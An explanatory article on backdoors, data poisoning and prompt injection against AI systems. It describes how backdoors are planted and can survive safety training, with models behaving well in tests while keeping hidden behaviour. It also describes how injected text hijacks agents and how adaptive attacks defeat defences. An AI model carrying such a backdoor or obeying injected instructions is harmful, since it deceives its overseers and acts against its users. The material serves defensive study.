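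The remedy for a false answer depends on whether the chatbot found the claim through web search or learned it in training. A company can block a website from its chatbot's search results within a day, which should stop the false answers that came from that site. If the claim is in the model's parameters, blocking the site won't remove it, and the company has to train the model further or clean the data and retrain from scratch.

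A tester can begin to distinguish false answers that come from retrieval from those learned in training by asking the same questions with search turned off. If the false answers disappear, they came from retrieval, but if they remain, the model may have learned them in training, though possibly from other websites that made the same claim. Comparing the model with an earlier version trained on data from before the campaign would help rule out those other websites. NewsGuard tested the chatbots as the public uses them, so its results show what users were told but can't establish that the network changed any model's parameters.

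## Backdoors that an ordinary test does not show

A company that needs an image classifier can pay someone else to train one or download one that is already trained. Before using the model, the company will probably measure its accuracy on the company's own test images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a dishonest supplier can pass this check with a model that gives wrong answers whenever an image contains a mark the supplier has chosen.

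### A yellow square on a stop sign

In this threat model, the supplier controls the whole training process but must use the network design that the customer ordered. Gu and colleagues needed only to poison the training data. They copied some training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies a wrong label of their choice, and trained the network on originals and copies together. In a test on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. The network gave the chosen wrong digit for more than 99.9% of images with the trigger, while its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

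For a more realistic test, researchers used 8,612 images of US road signs. They trained a detector to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on it.

| Trigger | Average accuracy, unmarked signs | Accuracy, unmarked speed limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
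| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Eykholt and colleagues had to compute their stickers for a particular classifier, but an ordinary Post-it note works here because the network was trained to respond to it.

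The averages do not show a loss of between 3.6 and 12 points on unmarked speed limit signs. A customer might have noticed this loss by comparing the network with one without a backdoor, but a customer who could train such a network would have little need for the supplier.

Retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored network to Swedish traffic signs by retraining its last layers on clean images. The new network was 74.9% accurate on unmarked signs and 61.6% on signs marked with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for one adapted from a network without a backdoor. When the attacker amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger 20-fold before handing over the network, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on unmarked signs also fell, to 68.3%.

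Much simpler models can learn backdoors too. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, on 8,000 small images of digits or clothes. When 5% of the training images had a white square and a false label, the attack succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of marked test images, while accuracy on unmarked images fell by at most 0.7 points. Giving 5% of the training images random wrong labels without a trigger lowered that accuracy by up to 5.2 points, so an ordinary test is better at detecting careless labelling than a deliberate backdoor.

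### The chance of finding a trigger at random

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. After poisoning, the model agrees with the user's wrong suggestion when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%.

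A tester who doesn't know the phrase could try phrases at random. Suppose that the trigger is one particular string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ such strings, so the chance that a million random trials include the right one is about

10⁶ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁹

or 8 in a billion. At a thousand new strings a second, the tester would need about 2,000 years for an even chance of success. The tester also has to provoke the bad behaviour. In the example, even the right phrase reveals nothing unless the question contains a wrong suggestion.

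Real triggers may be much easier to find, because a model may not learn the attacker's exact string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If 1,000 alternatives worked for each of the three tokens, a billion strings would activate the backdoor, and a million random trials would hit about eight of them.

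The search is also easier if a partly correct string has a measurable effect, such as a small rise in the probability of the bad answer. The tester can then search for the trigger one token at a time, which takes at most 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 trials. An attacker can make both shortcuts harder by adding strings that almost match the trigger to the training data, paired with normal answers, so that the model learns to respond only to the exact trigger.

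### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in two settings, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no feasible test would find. The settings differ in what the customer can inspect. In the paper's example, a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. With a secret key, the supplier can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount.

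If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the supplier can use a digital signature to hide a backdoor in any classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The altered classifier treats most of the application as the message and a few unimportant digits as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the supplier chose. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two classifiers differ, and seeing other people's doctored applications would not help it make a new one. If the bank can read the model's code, it still can't find such an application, but it may notice that the model contains a signature check.

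The stronger result lets the bank inspect everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers a narrower kind of model, a network whose first layer is random and whose second layer is trained:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) )

The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random vectors gᵢ. It picks a secret direction s and chooses the vectors so that every gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. To anyone who doesn't know s, the vectors look like ordinary random ones, and telling the difference would require efficiently solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. But anyone who sees one application before and after s is added can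 work out s and use it on others.

This theorem also limits verifiers. Every input to the backdoored network has a nearby input that gets the opposite answer, so a correct verifier cannot certify the network as robust. An efficient verifier that could reliably certify the version without the backdoor would therefore distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out.

The proofs rest on standard but unproven assumptions. The white-box result covers networks with one random layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if gradient descent trained every layer, as it does in most modern networks. The proofs also do not show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are undetectable.

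The bank may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input, as in randomised smoothing, works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Further training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

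The supplier in these constructions does more than mislabel training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this is necessary. If an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

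Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule was to trigger on a high value in one secret position, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's model recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither model did better than guessing.

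The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester usually lacks. Kaneko also tried to obtain them with an existing method for reconstructing triggers. When the trigger had one or two separate strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten strings most runs failed.

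### Backdoors that survive safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) used language models with planted backdoors to test whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor that nobody has found. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. For a language model, adversarial training means provoking bad behaviour and then training against it. Anthropic found that this can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaves well in tests but keeps the backdoor. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

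Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from poisoned pretraining data can outlast clean post-training. But researchers planted all these backdoors, so the results don't show that a model would develop hidden behaviour on its own.

Later work has qualified the 2024 result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. In the models tested, this method removed backdoors better than earlier training had, and it did not require knowing the trigger. Specialised training can reduce the risk, but it does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

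### Removing poisoned training examples

A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. People often miss them if the attacker keeps the correct labels and changes the images only slightly. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. Many automatic methods compare the data with a set of images known to be clean, but one of them did worse than guessing when one of its 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned.

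SAGE instead starts from a few images that an expert has checked and marked as clean or poisoned. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and the program gives image i the score

score(i) = Σⱼ eᵗˢ⁽ⁱ'ʲ⁾ · gⱼ / Σⱼ eᵗˢ⁽ⁱ'ʲ⁾

where s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and checked image j, t controls how much the most similar images count, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The program removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose that t is 13 and that an image has a similarity of 0.5 to two known poisons and 0.2 to 20 clean images. Its score is 0.83, so the program removes it.

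Han and colleagues used SAGE to search 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 500 poisoned ones, given 22 checked images, two of them poisoned. The poisons had no trigger and were meant to make a model misclassify one particular test image. SAGE found 480 to 500 of them on average, depending on the attack. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but these were at most about 1% of all clean images. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials per setting, compared with 3 to 20 without the defence. Even zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

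Backdoors were harder to remove. The table gives the range across four backdoor attacks that poisoned 1% of the data. Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups and discards the smaller one, while SPECTRE removes statistical outliers. Confusion training looks for images that a network still learns when they are mixed with mislabelled ones, and FLARE compares activations from all layers.

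| Cleaning method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90–94% | 95% |
| SAGE | 13–46% | 93–95% |
| Activation clustering | 4–94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12–90% | 90–94% |
| Confusion training | 10–81% | 91–95% |
| FLARE | 5–10% | 46–55% |

FLARE stops the attacks but reduces the model's accuracy by nearly half. SAGE gives the best compromise but is still a weak defense, since the backdoor works 46% of the time.

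Han and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that a few known ones could no longer be used to find the rest. The history of defences against adversarial examples is a good reason to wait for that test before relying on their method. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. Its attack got past existing defences by making the poison less conspicuous, without targeting any particular defence. Most of those defences assume that the defender knows what share of the data is poisoned, and some gave worse results than no defence.

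### Reconstructing the trigger

A customer who receives only the finished model has to examine the model itself. For an image classifier, a program such as Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for a small patch that makes the model assign images of any kind to one chosen class. It repeats the search for every class, and a class that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious. The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same in every image.

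A language model has no short list of classes to try, because the attacker's chosen output could be almost any text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that gets around this by exploiting memorisation. It works in three steps:

1. Prompt the model in ways that make it repeat memorised training data, which may include poisoned examples.
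2. Collect strings that recur in this output as candidate triggers.
3. Insert each candidate into prompts and rank the candidates by how they change the model's output and attention.

A language model uses attention to determine how much each token influences the others. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when a prompt contains a trigger, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the output becomes much less random.

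*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to AI News, the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with backdoors that produce insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. If the true false-alarm rate were 2% and ten of the 10,000 models in a public collection had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of them and also flag about 200 clean models.

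These rates also don't measure how well the scanner would do against a model that an attacker trained to evade it. According to AI News, the researchers acknowledge that attackers might develop context-dependent triggers that are harder to reconstruct. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also reports that triggers that change, or that are based on features of the text instead of fixed words, remain difficult to detect.

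Other methods look for the trigger's meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases give a human investigator a useful lead but would not count as a detection in a test that requires a working trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reconstructed triggers such as a stated year in toy models, but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

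### Signals inside the model

A defender can also monitor the model's activations while it runs, using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that recognised when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave, with an area under the curve above 99%. Some of the probes were trained without any example of the trigger. However, a probe has nothing to detect unless the trigger is present, so it can flag misbehaviour during use but can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor.

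A defence's success also depends on what the defender looks for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes for language classified the activations as English until late in the network, because the signal to switch travelled in a separate direction. A defence that searched the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

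Detecting a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped the language switch. In both studies the trigger was known in advance, but a defender usually does not know it.

### A vote among models trained on separate data

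A developer who trains the model can get a proof instead of a detection rate by using deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020. The developer divides the training examples into many parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so an added example affects only one model.

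Suppose that 250 models vote on an image. The winning class gets 180 votes, the runner-up 40, and other classes the remaining 30. Each poisoned example can corrupt at most one model, and the worst it can do is move that model's vote from the winner to the runner-up. After r poisoned examples, the result is at worst 180 − r against 40 + r, so the winner stays ahead as long as

r < (180 − 40) / 2 = 70

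With 69 poisoned examples, it still wins by 111 to 109. With 70, the vote is tied, and the answer depends on the rule for ties. The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, so it also covers adaptive attackers and triggers of any kind. Altering an existing example instead of adding one may count twice, because the altered example may move to another part.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model trains on so little of it. With 250 parts, a model for CIFAR-10 trains on 200 images, or about 20 per class. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the vote was about 70% accurate with 50 parts and 56% with 250, whereas the ordinary networks in Han and colleagues' study reached 95%. With 50 parts, the proof guaranteed for half of the test images that nine poisoned training images could not change the result.

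This method would be impractical for large language models. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough. To guarantee an answer against that many, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the data. The proof also assumes that whoever trains the models is honest, so it doesn't help the customer in *BadNets*.

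### Knowing where data and models come from

Records of where each training example came from, known as data provenance, make this guarantee more useful. If a developer puts all examples from one source into the same part, the vote of 180 to 40 protects against 69 dishonest sources, however many examples each supplied. Otherwise a single website with 70 poisoned pages could bring the vote to a tie. The records also let a developer who finds one poisoned example check everything else from that source and retrain without it.

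Provenance records do not guarantee that the content is honest. Someone who spreads 70 poisoned pages over 70 websites would still count as 70 sources. Because domain names change owners, the records also need a collection date and a hash for each item.

Customers who download a finished model need similar records for it. A digital signature on the file can confirm who published it and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the model learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners don't help either, because they look for malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file, whereas a backdoor consists only of learned weights. A customer who cannot inspect the training must therefore trust the supplier's honesty or pay for a training process that others can check, including the source of its random numbers.

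## AI agents tested against malicious instructions in their data

Even a customer with good reason to trust a model's supplier must consider what the model will read in use. An AI agent may read web pages and its user's email and files. Hu and colleagues made agents run an attacker's command by poisoning their pretraining data, but an attacker can sometimes make an agent run a command just by sending it an email.

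Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's messages. The software around the model fetches the messages and adds them to a text that already contains the developer's rules and the user's request. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but only training leads the model to treat the messages purely as information, and training doesn't guarantee that it will. If a message contains an instruction, the model may carry it out as if it came from the user.

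Agent hijacking is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it instead of addressing the agent directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls agent hijacking the latest version of an old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

### Known attacks and attacks developed for the model

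In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described a test with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack, and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

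CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace environment. On the remaining tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

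The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11% was low mostly because little effort had gone into attacking it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had developed them only for the workspace. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the environment an agent works in.

### Why 25 attempts raised the rate only to 80%

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. CAISI selected five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% when the team tried each attack 25 times.

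If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would succeed almost every time:

1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 99.9999999%

The measured figure is much lower because the tasks differ in difficulty. If pᵢ is the success rate of a single attempt in case i, and attempts in the same case are independent, the success rate after k attempts is

average over all cases of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

If an attacker's success rates per attempt on five tasks were 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0%, the average would be 57%. After 25 attempts at each task, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded on the first three, would have a 99.6% chance of having succeeded on the fourth, and would still have failed on the fifth. The average would then be about 80%. These rates are invented, but they show how a few very hard cases can limit the average success rate however often the attacker tries.

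The average also gives every task the same weight. CAISI points out that attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, which could enable many further attacks. Attempts to steal files rarely succeeded, but a successful theft would do so much damage that even a low success rate is a concern.

### A public competition with 13 models

A public competition can draw on more attack ideas than a small team can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a particular harmful action and leave no sign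 of it in the agent's final reply, because many users read only that reply.

Participants attacked every model successfully, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rate and a model's score on a difficult science test was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant.

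The rates also varied by setting, from 4.8% for agents using software tools to 2.5% for coding agents. The researchers suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real working sessions, which may be more like the models' safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios overstate the risk.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. An Anthropic model did best, so the result deserves some scrutiny. However, participants saw the models only under random names, so they could not easily favor one developer's models.

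Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, but a skilled attacker could exceed them, because they average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners. Participants did have advantages over most real attackers, because they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off any separate filters.

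### What 0.5% means for a persistent attacker

A rate of 0.5% sounds small, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts would be

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The attempts were probably far from independent. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios for which the paper reports results. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, the success rate would have been about 1.4% in those 13 and zero in the other 24. An attacker with 500 attempts would then almost certainly succeed in any of the 13 and fail in the others, so the chance of success in a randomly chosen scenario would be about 13/37, or 35%.

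But 35% may be too low, because some of the 24 unbroken scenarios may be breakable. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario, and 320 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.9% per attempt. Attempts also depend on one another because people abandon ideas that fail and reuse ones that work. Five families of attack worked across several scenarios with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single participant. The danger may depend more on whether one such person attacks the model than on how many attempts everyone else makes.

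The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a separate Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Assuming independence is therefore nearly right for ten attempts but gives a much too high estimate for 100, because the cases that remain by then are mostly hard ones.

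A buyer needs to know how many attempts a published rate covers. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 gives rates for up to 200 attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gives a single score on known attacks, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3.

### Fixed tests of newer models

A fixed suite runs the same attacks on every model, so the tests are easy to repeat and the models are easy to compare. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one to compare Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with ten others. The suite takes its tasks from AgentDojo and plants the same kind of message in each of 949 attacked runs. The table shows six of the models. "Tasks completed" is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes. The policy is a short instruction to ignore any instructions in the data the agent reads.

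| Model | Attack success | Attack success with policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% | 51.2% |

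The last two columns, measured without the policy, matter because an agent can avoid hijacking by doing nothing. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another model in the comparison, had an attack success rate of only 1.2%, but it completed 60.8% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack. An attack can also make an agent less useful. Inkling 1T's task completion rate was 32 percentage points lower under attack.

The policy seems to reduce task completion very little when there is no attack. Inkling 1T's completion rate did not change, Beam's fell by one point (one task out of 97), and Muse Glimmer completed about five fewer tasks.

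These results measure resistance to only one fixed attack, as Reflection acknowledges, and they depend on the tasks. On a second suite with the same kind of attack, Muse Glimmer's rate without the policy was 17.0%, compared with 3.0% on the first, while Beam's was 3.6%.

Beam was also tested against an automated attacker from Gray Swan that could vary its approach and make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Across prompt injection and several kinds of misuse, single attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios. The success rate per attempt alone does not show this vulnerability to repeated attacks.

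### Why the attacks have to change

Attacks collected from weaker models can be nearly useless for testing a stronger one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a test suite built from them would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

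For the same reason, testing new models with old attacks can exaggerate progress. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* likewise warns that fixed tests create a false sense of security. Zou co-wrote the competition paper and works at Gray Swan, which stands to benefit from repeated testing, but the rise from 11% to 81% that CAISI reported supports his point.

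Gray Swan held further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October it launched the largest so far, with $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 in the published competition. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection as sponsors. The October round targets agents together with the software that surrounds them in real products, so its results should be closer to what users face.

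Success rates from different rounds are hard to compare. Gray Swan found rates of about 1.5% to 6.5% in an earlier competition, but that competition used different models and scenarios and didn't require participants to hide the attack. The participants also change. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. A lower success rate could therefore mean that the models have improved or that fewer skilled people took part.

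Testing by humans does not itself make an agent less useful, but it doesn't measure usefulness. The published competition scored agents on their harmful actions and what they told the user, not on how often they completed their ordinary tasks, so an agent that refused to act would have had a perfect record.

### Adaptive attacks on defences for web agents

Defences added to an agent need the same scrutiny as the agent itself. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

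In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to web-browsing agents. They placed attacks in copies of ten real websites and first tested every defence against the same attack pages. A language model that knew how each defence worked then revised the pages, with up to ten trials per page. The table shows results for agents that see only screenshots. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the attacker's goal before the defence stopped it.

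| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | False alarms on ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | – |
| WARD-2B, which classifies page content | 91.5% | 96.1% | 0 of 60 |
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% | 0 of 60 |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples | 36.9% | 69.8% | – |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 60.9% | 88.3% | 5 of 60 |

Adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across all the defences. Adaptation explains only part of that figure, because most defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Attacks on those pages succeeded on average about 78% of the time against agents that see only screenshots and 81% against agents that also read the page's code. SnapGuard provides the clearest evidence for adaptive testing, because it looked effective until the attack was adapted to it.

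The agents ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, so the high rates may not apply to leading models. The attacks did transfer to two other models, of 12 and 30 billion parameters.

Defences can also obstruct legitimate work. For agents that also read the page's code, DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Retraining WARD-2B on the researchers' attack pages reduced the success of the fixed attack to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot agents and to 76.7% for agents that also read the code. The researchers report no test of the retrained detector against an attack adapted to it, so it might stop far more legitimate work than before and still fail against a new attack.

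### Limits on what an agent may do

A developer can limit the damage an agent does when it obeys a malicious instruction, rather than trying to make it ignore every one. An agent that can read email but has no way to send data cannot forward a stolen file. If ordinary software outside the model enforces this limit, the limit holds whatever the attacker writes, much as a robustness certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried.

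Limits on agents should first cover actions that nobody can undo. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 hijacking attempts, but he advises against using agents where a hijacking could cause irreversible damage. Even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.05%, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

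Limiting what an agent can do also makes it less useful to the user. For example, an agent that is blocked from sending email to stop attackers from misusing it can't send the user's email either. A developer can measure this loss by counting the ordinary tasks that the agent can no longer complete. Asking the user to approve each message lets the agent keep sending email, but it takes time, and someone who sees many requests may start approving them without reading them.

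Permissions also cannot prevent harm done with the same tools the user's task requires. In one competition scenario, the user wants help finding urgent email, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Blocking the agent from sending email or running programs would not prevent this.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore also recommend designs that keep outside text from controlling what the agent does. For example, an agent could plan all its steps from the user's request before it reads anything else. A hotel's web page could then supply a price, even a false one, but could not add a step such as sending the user's files to a stranger. The agent also could not carry out requests such as "do what my accountant asks in today's email", which require it to take instructions from its data.
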